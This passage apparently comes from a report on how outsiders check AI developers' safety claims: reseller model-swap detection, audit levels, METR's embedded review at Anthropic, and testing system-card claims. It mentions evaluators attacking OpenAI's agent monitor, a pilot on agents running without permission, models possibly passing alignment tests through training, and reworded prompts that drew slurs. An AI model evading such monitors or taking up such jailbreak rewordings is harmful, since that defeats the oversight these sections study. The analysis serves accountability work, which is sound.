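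*Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) investigates a different problem, which arises in long conversations. A reseller could answer the first four turns with the real model and then switch to a cheap one. The cheap model tends to imitate the style of the earlier answers, which makes it harder to recognise. A text classifier's detection rate fell from 97% to 72% when DeepSeek's model took over from Claude Sonnet, and from 87% to 54% when Claude Haiku, a cheaper Anthropic model, took over. Switching this way in an eight-turn conversation would cut the reseller's bill by 52% to 61%.

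Long conversations also cause tests to wrongly flag honest sellers. Tian tried a test that asks models for random numbers and compares their answers late in a conversation with their answers in fresh ones. It wrongly flagged the real Sonnet in 28% of long conversations and the real Gemma, a Google model, in all of them. Tian's alternative, LINEUP, sends the same conversation history to the official model several times and checks whether the seller's reply stands out from the official replies.

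| Method | What the tester needs | False alarms | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBF (Fang and colleagues) | Access to the official service | None in 16 checks | All 155 full substitutions; 95% in simulations where 15% of requests went to a substitute |
| API-TAIL (Mei and colleagues) | The claimed model's weights | At most 6.9% for each of 26 honest endpoints | With 200 requests, 10% of them substituted: at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, near zero in one |
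| LINEUP (Tian) | Access to the official service and the conversation history | 5.6% | 81% of substituted conversations after four checked replies |

These rates come from different models and kinds of cheating, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. KBF raised no false alarms in 16 independent checks, but by the same calculation as for a perfect refusal score, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%. It also raised none in another 30 checks under varied settings. At LINEUP's rate, an auditor who tested 100 honest resellers once each would wrongly flag five or six, so one failed test is not enough evidence to accuse a reseller publicly.

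In the test behind the near-zero result for API-TAIL, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served on the developer's own platform. The method detected this substitute at most 7% of the time in long answers. Closely related models are hard to tell apart by their text, but their safety training may differ.

API-TAIL also flagged a seller that openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. These are false alarms if the audit is only meant to detect whether the seller swapped the model. But customers have good reason to care about an added system prompt if they want to know whether the developer's safety results still apply.

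None of the methods in the table can check a developer's claims about its own service. KBF and LINEUP treat the official service as genuine, and API-TAIL needs weights that closed developers do not publish. Chauvin's method can monitor an official service, but it detects only changes made after someone records a baseline, so it would miss any change the developer made between testing and launch.

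### When a change should trigger disclosure or retesting

Rules on AI often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining either term precisely. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers to replace such terms.

- **Capability:** a change moves the model's scores or refusals past a set limit, or gives it a dangerous ability it lacked. The provider repeats the full safety evaluation.
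- **Drift:** answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift past a set limit. The provider updates its documentation.
- **Component:** the provider changes a part such as the system prompt, a filter, the router, the tools or the computing budget for each answer. It publishes a log entry within a fixed time.

In the June example, loosening the filter would require a log entry even if refusals had stayed the same. The fall from 98% to 91% would probably also require a new evaluation, though Abraham and Bucknall do not settle on the limits that would trigger one. They expect companies to dispute these limits, since each trigger adds cost and reduces their freedom to change products quickly.

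As the researchers acknowledge, a provider can game fixed prompts by keeping its answers to them steady while other answers change. Rotating the prompts, or letting approved outsiders keep some of them secret, would make this harder. Small losses that are each below the limit can also add up across versions, as they can with marginal claims, unless the provider compares each version with the last one it fully evaluated.

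The component trigger covers changes that users would otherwise never hear about, but outsiders can't see most of those components and have to rely on the provider to report honestly. The trigger would also have missed the faults in Anthropic's infrastructure, because nobody had decided to change anything, though a drift test might have caught them. A provider that edits its system prompt every day would produce a very long log, and readers would need to know which entries could affect safety.

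### Models that anyone can download

With open weights, outsiders can partly verify for themselves that a model is the one the report describes. If the developer publishes the hash of the file it tested, anyone can check that a downloaded copy matches and rerun the tests. A signature on the file adds evidence of who released it. But anyone who downloads the model can retrain it, merge it with another model or remove its refusals, and upload the result with the original card. The card's safety results no longer apply to the modified model.

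Under Chae and colleagues' card template, the safety results apply only to one release and checkpoint, and anyone who modifies the model must update or replace the card. They recommend repeating safety tests after any fine-tuning and marking which parts of the old card still hold. The template also includes questions for the original developer about how little effort it takes to bypass the safeguards and how little extra training weakens them. For an open model, these answers are more useful than a refusal rate alone, since the developer cannot stop people from trying to bypass or weaken the safeguards.

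They also propose aligning the card with the acceptable use policy and the licence. The developer checks that the policy forbids the dangerous uses the card identifies, that the licence reflects the card's limitations, and that all three documents refer to each other. To show how this could work, they rewrote the Apache 2.0 licence to attach the use policy and to require the model card in place of the usual copyright notice. The rewritten licence also covers the model's outputs, including their use for training other models.

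Aligned documents would tell honest developers what they may do and what they need to retest, but would have less effect on people who intend harm. Open-source licences rest on copyright, and Chae and colleagues acknowledge that courts may not treat model weights as copyrightable. Original developers also have few ways to find out what others do with their models. The researchers therefore suggest that hosting sites require people to acknowledge the safety information before downloading a model, and that they remove models that people repeatedly misuse. Sites can do this without going to court, though copies already downloaded will stay in circulation.

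### Policy Cards

A claim's conditions usually appear in a document that the running system never uses. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes putting the rules for a deployment in a machine-readable file that accompanies an AI agent. Each rule specifies an action, a condition, and whether to allow the action, deny it or refer it to a person. The file also lists the records the operator must keep, the events that count as automatic failures, and the card's start and expiry dates.

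One example is an agent that makes bank payments. It may pay up to 2,000 if the customer has passed identity checks, the risk score is below 0.70, the payee is not new, and the device and sanctions checks are satisfactory. A higher risk score sends the payment to a supervisor, and a sanctions match blocks it. In a second example, an agent that sorts patients by urgency may suggest a category but may never diagnose or prescribe.

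Mavračić describes a cycle called Declare-Do-Audit. Before launch, a program checks the card, and the operator records its version and hash. While the agent works, software applies the rules and logs each decision. Auditors later compare the logs with the card. Any edit to the rules creates a new version that needs approval, so the version history could supply part of the log that a component trigger requires.

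This could work well for some claims. The email company judged its assistant acceptable as long as it could only save drafts, and set that judgement to expire no later than 4 November. A Policy Card could prohibit sending messages and expire on the same date. If separate software checks every action against the card, the assistant cannot send mail even if an attacker instructs it to.

That protection depends on the separate software. Mavračić also describes agents that read and apply their own cards, but a model that follows an attacker's instructions might also ignore its card. The paper includes a program that checks whether a card is complete and consistent, but leaves translating the card's rules into existing enforcement languages to future work. The examples pass that check, but the paper reports no test of how often agents break the rules.

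A card can also pass the check and still leave some cases uncovered. None of the three payment rules printed in the paper covers a low-risk payment of 500 to a new payee. The first rule excludes new payees, the second refers payments to new payees to a supervisor only if they are 1,000 or more, and the third applies only to problems such as a sanctions match. Unless another rule in the full card covers this case, the outcome depends on the software's default. A safe default would deny anything the card does not cover.

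Policy Cards cannot enforce some conditions. For example, the email assistant's 1.5% leak rate holds in use only if real attackers resemble the testers. Customers also have to trust the operator's logs, because Mavračić leaves practical cryptographic proofs of compliance to future work. Those logs may not show when the model changes. The patient-sorting agent's card requires a record of the model version for each case, but if the operator records an alias such as "deepseek-chat", the entry will look the same before and after the change.

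## Having outsiders check what cannot be published

A developer can show outsiders the prompts, logs or model weights that it will not publish, and let them report their conclusions. If they confirm a claim, it becomes a verified claim, meaning that someone other than its author has checked it against evidence within a stated scope. Readers need to know that scope because the same sentence in a system card can describe very different checks. "Independent experts found no serious problems" might follow a week of prompting the model or a year of reading the company's internal messages.

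### The Epic sepsis model

In one well-documented medical case, an outside check contradicted a developer's figures. Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to hospitals, sold a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would give 0.5.

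In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays in their hospital. The AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model issued alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 stays in which the patient had sepsis. About one alert in eight was correct. Epic objected that hospitals should tune the model before using it. In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own data first.

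The Michigan team tested one hospital system, so the model may have done better elsewhere. But they didn't need Epic's evidence, because they had their own records of which of their patients had sepsis. Nobody has comparable records for checking a claim that a language model cannot help a terrorist make a weapon. Outsiders usually need the developer's cooperation to check such a claim, so the developer can influence how thorough the check is.

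### Four kinds of check

| Check | What outsiders examine | What they might conclude | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing through an interface | The model's answers, sometimes with filters off | "In a week, we could not get useful weapons advice" | Abilities that need better elicitation; the company's internal use of the model |
| Testing with internal access | Logs, monitoring systems, model internals, staff | "An agent could evade this monitoring system" | Systems that nobody showed them |
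| Reviewing a written risk report | The developer's argument and evidence | "The evidence does not support the conclusion" | Evidence that the developer left out |
| Reviewing compliance | The company's framework and its decision records | "The company followed its own release rules" | Dangers that the rules do not cover |

SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 through an interface for about a week. METR's *Updates* page lists a more intrusive exercise from October 2026. One employee each from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They found several new weaknesses and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began. Testers who could only send prompts to a released model would not have discovered this lack of monitoring. OpenAI has since extended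 monitoring to all such runs of its strongest models, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment*.

Reviewers of a written report can reach a firm verdict without testing the model. In May 2026, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026) assessed the part of an Anthropic risk report which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. The reviewers asked whether the report explained its evidence clearly, whether its reasoning supported its claims, and whether they agreed with those claims. They decided that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. They knew that Anthropic had left some non-public evidence out of the report, but they did not review whether it should have.

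A company can follow its safety framework without its models being safe. Suppose the framework requires a senior manager to approve each release. An auditor who finds the signed approval can confirm that the company kept this rule, even if the manager signed without reading anything. Risk can also be low when compliance is in doubt. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A system card that reported only the agreement on risk would omit the finding most relevant to compliance.

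### Assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe the depth of a check. Each level involves more access than the one below it.

| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Interface access to several versions; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policy | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
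| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to model internals; test logs, safety cases, decision records; interviews | Cherry-picked results; policies that staff ignore | Systems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
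| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. Suppose a company claims that its model passed every required test before release. An AAL-1 auditor reads the policy, interviews key staff and largely believes them. An AAL-2 auditor also reads the checklist for that release and reruns a sample of the tests. An AAL-3 auditor can watch the company make the release decision. An AAL-4 auditor allows for the possibility that the company has falsified its logs, so they also test the hardware and the logging system.

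In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 to be the peak of current practice. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-year and the two highest levels in 2027 at the earliest, with heavy investment. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in more auditing. However, an AAL-1 audit would cost little relative to the budgets of the companies being audited.

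A level describes how confident the auditor is, not how safe the company is, so an AAL-3 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company's safeguards are poor. Some projects also don't fit a single level. SecureBio's week with GPT-5.5 was shorter than a typical AAL-1 audit, and the three-week exercise at OpenAI combined a short AAL-1 timetable with much deeper access. An auditor should therefore state the duration, access and methods separately, in addition to any level.

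Audits also go out of date. Under the proposal, each conclusion would come with a list of the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would lapse or drop to a lower level after a material change. At AAL-2, auditors would also build statistical signatures of the model they examined and compare them with the model customers use. This would supply part of the chain of custody that Abraham and Bucknall found missing.

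### What an auditor should disclose

*Audit Cards* proposes that auditors report six features of their work, justify their choices, and state their assumptions and limits. The researchers scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, published from 2023 to 2025, giving 2 for comprehensive information, 1 for minimal and 0 for none.

| Feature | What to report | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
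| Who | Auditors' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | The system, the purpose, and what would make the result obsolete | 1.25 |
| How | The procedure and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access | Kind of access, safeguards on or off, time, computing power, funding | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How the developer chose the auditors, who paid them, and their incentives | 0.15 |
| Review | Who checked the work, and how to request corrections | 1.10 |

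No report scored 2 on either access or integrity. Thirteen of the 20 gave no information about access, and 17 gave none about how the evaluators were chosen or paid. Many of the 20 came from developers testing their own models, who may have thought the answers obvious. But all seven reports from outside bodies (METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute) also scored zero on integrity, and four of them scored zero on access.

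The scores predate the reports of 2026, some of which are much franker about access and redactions.

A useful disclosure can be short, as in this example: "Two chemists and a security engineer tested the 4 May snapshot for three weeks, with filters off and no access to weights. The developer chose us and paid a fixed fee. It could correct factual errors and remove trade secrets, and it removed one table that our second finding depends on." A reader can tell from this that the fee did not depend on the result, that the team had limited time, and which finding to treat with caution.

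### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a team from METR unusually deep access, like an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto publication. The team has six members, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and office space. By the criteria of Brundage and colleagues, this arrangement is probably closest to AAL-2, because Anthropic grants the access voluntarily, whereas an AAL-3 auditor needs authority to examine anything.

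Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes, but it does have some control. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to redact "certain sensitive findings". The terms were broader for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published three weeks after the announcement. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

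METR used that right to report that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A table in the report lists the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might therefore have drawn a different conclusion from it, but nobody outside the two organisations can check this.

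A House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions, and White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December. White summarised METR's finding that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI is likely responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic broadly agreed with this finding, but refused to give the committee the unredacted report because the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

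Private access still gave the public information that was missing from Anthropic's published August risk report. In that report, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it thought a higher true figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

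Reviewers can also check the redactions. METR (2025) did so for an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models. It found that Anthropic's published reasons justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version marked them accurately. For the 2026 assessment, Anthropic could also set a date for releasing the redacted passages, since information that would help a rival this year may be of little use in two years. METR could publish a hash of the full report now so that any later changes could be detected.

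Other developers have given outsiders access for shorter projects. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot assessed whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without people's knowledge or permission. It covered whole companies instead of single models, and METR designed it to be repeated at intervals, so it could catch risks from models that a company never releases. Barrett and colleagues' outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case went into less depth because they worked mostly without the developer's help.

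### Pay, independence and time

An evaluator who relies on a company for money may hesitate to criticise it. Anthropic has an evaluation partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet.

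Brundage and colleagues don't want an auditor's fee to depend on what it finds, and they want auditors to avoid relying heavily on any one client. Other professions often cap any one client's share at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. That cap would be hard to meet in frontier AI, because an auditor with five equal clients gets 20% of its fees from each. For AAL-3 audits, the paper requires someone other than the audited company to pay. It also proposes a public body to oversee auditors, like the one that oversees company accountants in the United States.

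METR avoids part of this problem. It says that it is funded by donations and discloses any conflicts of interest it cannot remove, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. It raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. But METR still depends on the companies for access, and would have little to evaluate without it.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and METR's people are too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges is right that the comparison is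 weak, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

METR's record partly answers this objection. METR published its criticism of the February risk report in May 2026, and Anthropic still gave it more access five months later. But METR might soften a more damaging finding, and other outsiders would have no way to tell. Only a law could make the access permanent, and neither California nor New York yet requires outside audits.

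Few people have the skills for this work, and many of them have worked for the companies or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let recent employees join an audit as specialists with a narrow task if the auditor discloses it. That seems a sensible compromise for a small field, though the person best able to judge a technical point may also have a conflict of interest.

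Short testing windows limit what outsiders can find, and a developer in a hurry to release has little reason to extend them. Embedding evaluators in the company is the best answer so far. They can watch a model during training and talk to staff before a decision, instead of receiving a finished model a few days before launch. But it also means more people can leak or lose the company's secrets. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, they probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case.

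Even an independent, well-paid team with plenty of time would lack settled methods. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the state of the science as well as the field's independence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies rarely make standard claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody knows whether a model scores well on alignment tests because it behaves well or because training taught it to pass. Financial auditors apply accounting rules that took decades to develop, while AI evaluators often have to invent a rule and apply it in the same month. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public so that other experts can dispute the methods.

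### Tests that the public can replay

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, has proposed tests that the public can replay. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of the METR arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

An evaluator could combine confidential and public testing by splitting a test set. Suppose it writes 500 scenarios to check whether an AI agent obeys an order to stop. It publishes 100 of them, chosen at random, with the grading rules, the settings and the recorded answers, and keeps the other 400 secret so that developers cannot train on them. Because the split is random, the two sets should give similar results. Anyone can then run the public 100 on the live product. A stop rate of 99% in the evaluator's report and 85% in the public rerun would be a reason to ask whether the model has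 changed.

The public set would lose value as models learned it from their training data, so the evaluator would have to replace it regularly with tests from the secret set. People who replay the tests would also need permission, since some providers' terms may restrict benchmarking. Replay suits only tests that are safe to publish. It could show whether a customer's agent stops when told to, but not whether the weapons test behind a redacted page was any good, or what a company's unreleased models are doing on its own servers. For those, the public still depends on the few people the company gives access to.

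## Testing published claims against a running model

Anyone with an account can test some of a developer's published claims without the developer's help. Someone who simply tries to provoke a bad answer may well succeed, and then find that no sentence in the system card ruled it out. It works better to start from the card:

1. Extract each sentence that asserts something about the system's behaviour or safety, along with its heading and any settings given nearby.
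2. Sort the claims by whether a user could observe anything that counts for or against them.
3. Trace each claim to the evidence the developer offers, and write down the assumption that connects the two.
4. Choose a test that bears on the exact wording, and decide in advance which results would count against the claim.
5. Read every apparent failure, and a sample of the apparent passes.
6. Report the outcome for each claim separately, with the date, model name and settings.

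### Which claims a user can test

In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method, LEST (LLM Evaluation through Specification-driven Testing), to the system cards of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They used it on claims about mental health and self-harm, violent or otherwise harmful content, and bias. Software picked out 178 candidate sentences. Three researchers read each one independently and kept 56 as claims. They rejected plans, sample prompts and sentences that only described how a test worked. The software had found 10 of the 15 relevant sections, so the cards probably contain more claims.

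A claim counted as testable if someone could write a prompt whose answer would be evidence for or against it. Twenty-nine of the 56 claims were testable, 20 of 31 for Opus 4.8 and 9 of 25 for GPT-5.5. Of the other 27, 18 concerned internal behaviour or a test process that outsiders cannot repeat, and six concerned one component in isolation, such as a filter. No answer could have objectively settled the last three.

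Users cannot test internal safeguards by prompting the model, because they see the same reply whether or not the safeguards are working. For example, OpenAI says in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that it monitors all of the model's tool-using work for outside customers for signs of misalignment. A customer could not confirm this however many prompts they sent. Checking the claim requires access to OpenAI's logs.

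Claims about training have a similar problem. Suppose a developer says it filtered personal information out of its training data. If the model recites a stranger's home address, the filter missed that address but may still have removed millions of others. If the model never recites one, the developer may have filtered the data well or trained the model to refuse such requests.

Only selected users can test certain claims. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products share one underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. A member of the public who tests Fable learns little about how Mythos handles a request that Fable's safeguards would block.

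Moshood and colleagues advise developers to word safety claims in terms of behaviour that outsiders can observe. This is good advice for claims about behaviour, but the share of testable claims is a poor measure of a card's quality. A developer could raise that share by deleting everything about monitoring and security, which would leave readers less informed.

### Mapping the argument

A diagram of the argument helps readers trace a claim to its evidence. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided arguments into parts, three of which matter most here: the claim, the grounds (the evidence offered) and the warrant (the assumption that lets the grounds support the claim). Developers usually publish the claim and the grounds but leave readers to work out the warrant.

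Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, in *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, used diagrams based on Toulmin's scheme to analyse OpenAI's card for GPT-5. Two annotators, one with a background in AI safety and the other in machine learning, collected claims from the card and checked them with a third expert in about ten hours of meetings, which left 74 claims. The annotators then inferred the requirement each claim seemed meant to satisfy. They met with the third expert again to merge and reword these, which left 22 requirements, none of which OpenAI had explicitly stated as requirements.

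The evidence was very unevenly spread. Twenty-nine of the 74 claims bore on the requirement that GPT-5 have little or no dangerous ability in chemistry and biology. Only one bore on the requirement that GPT-5 be fair. The diagram for fairness has three boxes:

| Part of the argument | In the diagram | What a reader should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | GPT-5 is fair | Fair to whom, and in what tasks? |
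| Warrant | Benchmarking model biases | Does a good score on this benchmark show that a model treats people fairly? |
| Grounds | The result on BBQ, a public test of social bias | What was the score, and under what settings? |

The middle box gives a method but not the assumption behind it, so the reader has to spell that out. The assumption looks weak because OpenAI did not define fairness in the card and BBQ covers a limited set of stereotypes. As Khuu and colleagues note, researchers in Korea found they had to add questions about biases specific to Korean culture.

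A diagram can also show when several claims depend on the same thing. OpenAI discusses chemical and biological risks together, but the biology case includes several kinds of evaluation, while the chemistry case rests on one threshold assessment and the claim that safeguards work. Safeguards account for half the evidence across both subjects. If they failed, only the threshold assessment would support the chemistry case.

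The researchers reconstructed the requirements themselves, and some are doubtful. One is that GPT-5 "shall maximize its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope", although OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a danger in its safety framework. Another concerns emotional dependence on the chatbot, but the card contains only an intention to do more research on this, which Moshood's team would have excluded as a plan. Careful readers can therefore extract different lists of claims from the same card, so they should publish the original sentence beside each claim.

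### Choosing the test

A prompt can be on the same subject as a claim without testing that claim. LEST used 97 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark of requests that a model should refuse. Three researchers judged whether each prompt tested each testable claim in the same subject area. Only 17 of the 29 testable claims had at least one suitable prompt.

Refusal was the right measure for 11 of the 29 claims, and the benchmark covered nine of those. One of the other 18 stated that models will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts", so a tester who got the model to comply would have confirmed the claim rather than refuted it.

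The numbers in a claim also limit what can contradict it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the model responded harmlessly to 99.05% of single messages about suicide and self-harm that posed a potential risk. That rate implies roughly one harmful response per hundred such messages, so one bad answer is no evidence against it, though it would be evidence against a claim that the model never gives harmful answers about self-harm.

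The settings matter at least as much. The 99.05% figure is for the model called through Anthropic's API without a system prompt. On claude.ai, where Anthropic adds its own instructions, the figure was 99.94%. In longer simulated conversations, the model behaved appropriately throughout in only 58% of cases through the API and 78% on claude.ai. A tester who gets a bad answer in a long conversation on claude.ai has seen a weakness that Anthropic disclosed and has not contradicted the single-message figure.

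### Checking failures by hand

Both models refused more than 95% of the 97 original prompts. Moshood and colleagues then used software to produce 1,836 reworded versions and sent them to both models. Three judge models voted on whether each answer was a refusal. They flagged 312 apparent failures, in which a model had refused the original prompt but seemed not to refuse a reworded version.

The models answered about 3,400 reworded versions of prompts they had originally refused, and 312 of the answers (9.1%) appeared to be failures. The three researchers read all 312 and confirmed 19, or 0.6% of all answers. In 159 cases, they decided that the reworded prompt no longer asked for anything harmful. In another 135, the harmful intent was clear or at least possible, but in 94 of these the model had not really complied. The remaining cases were unclear or the researchers disagreed about them.

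Spot-checking the reworded prompts would not have revealed the size of this error. In a sample of 150, 89% kept their harmful intent, but only 28% of the flagged cases clearly did. This is probably because a model is much more willing to answer a request that rewording has made harmless, so faulty test items are overrepresented among the apparent failures. Repeating the prompts would not have fixed this either. When the researchers reran the flagged prompts four times, the judges again counted about 80% of the answers as compliant, since a model will usually answer a harmless question each time it is asked.

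The figure of 19 may still be too low, because nobody read the answers the judges passed. A tester with limited time should read all the apparent failures and a random sample of the rest.

Moshood and colleagues traced the confirmed failures back to the nine claims and found that the failures contradicted six of them. Comparing their results side by side shows that this conclusion depends on only a few answers.

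| Card and subject | Claims | Testable by prompting | Covered, with refusal the right test | Contradicted | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, mental health | 21 | 14 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Opus 4.8, harmful content | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Opus 4.8, bias | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5, mental health | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, harmful content | 25 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5, bias | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
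| Total | 56 | 29 | 9 | 6 | 19 |

One answer about mental health contradicted four claims because the researchers had matched its prompt to all four. Six confirmed failures on harmful content contradicted no claims in the Opus 4.8 card because the researchers had not matched the prompts that produced them to either covered claim. GPT-5.5 failed four times on bias, but the researchers had found no bias claims in its card to contradict. The "six of nine" figure is therefore weak evidence of how often either model misbehaves, and a developer can avoid contradiction by claiming less.

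### A disputed counterexample

The one contradicted claim about bias comes from the BBQ section of the Opus 4.8 card. The benchmark's questions come in two versions. In one, the passage leaves out the information needed to answer, so the right answer is "unknown". In the other, the passage supplies it. Opus 4.8 got 99.9% of the first kind right but only 72.1% of the second, down from 81.3% for Opus 4.7. In about 97% of its mistakes on the second kind, it said the answer could not be determined.

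Anthropic concluded that the model abstains on questions it could answer, "which reduces informativeness but does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". Moshood's team tested this claim by asking for racial slurs. Opus 4.8 refused the original request but answered a reworded version with a list of slurs, which it said might be useful for education or content moderation. It did the same in all four repeats.

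The researchers acknowledge that the sentence was about BBQ, but they read its last clause as a claim that the model does not produce unfair outputs. The grammar suggests a narrower reading, that abstaining does not produce them. The researchers' quotation also omits the sentence's opening words, "This reflects over-refusal rather than bias", which tie it to the drop in accuracy. A request for slurs is not a BBQ question, and the model did not abstain. The test found an inconsistency in the model, but it did not contradict this claim.

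Anthropic had stated the scope, but outside the sentence itself. The section heading names the benchmark, and the notes to the tables give the settings (no extended thinking, no system prompt). A safer version, which nobody could mistake for a promise about slurs, would read, "On BBQ, about 97% of the model's wrong answers to answerable questions were abstentions, and its measured bias was close to zero."

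The card itself offers a better challenge to the original sentence, because it shows that accuracy since Opus 4.7 fell most on questions about disability and nationality. Suppose a passage makes clear that a wheelchair user, rather than a colleague, solved a problem at work, and the model replies that nobody can tell who solved it. BBQ would count this as an abstention, but a model that withheld credit from disabled people more often than from others would arguably be treating them unfairly. A tester could check for this by comparing how often the model abstains when the correct answer favours a member of each group.

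The dispute arose at the step where the researchers agreed least, which was deciding whether refusal was the right test for a claim. Their agreement on this was 0.46, compared with 0.91 on what counted as a claim, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Without the disputed claim, five of the remaining eight are contradicted, four of them by the same answer.

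### When a test finds nothing

Moshood and colleagues report "no counterexample observed" for the three covered claims that survived, and do not call them verified. No number of refusals can prove that a model always refuses, because a single later bad answer would refute the claim. A test with no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but only for requests like those in the test.

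*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) works out how badly black-box evaluation can fail when live requests differ from test requests. One of its examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain almost no snow, bought by someone who lives where it snows all winter.

Suppose a chatbot is safe except when a request has some unusual feature, such as a regional dialect, and one test prompt in 10,000 has that feature. A tester who draws 2,000 prompts at random has an 82% chance of missing the feature entirely (0.9999²⁰⁰⁰). The tester would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of drawing it at least once. If a fifth of one customer's requests have the feature, and the model always fails on them, its failure rate for that customer will be 20%, even though the 2,000-prompt test probably found no failures.

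Better statistics cannot remove the problem. Let ε be the share of test prompts with the feature, δ the share of live requests with it, and L the difference in failure rate that it makes. Srivastava proves that any method of estimating the live failure rate from m random test prompts will, for some models, be wrong on average by at least

(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

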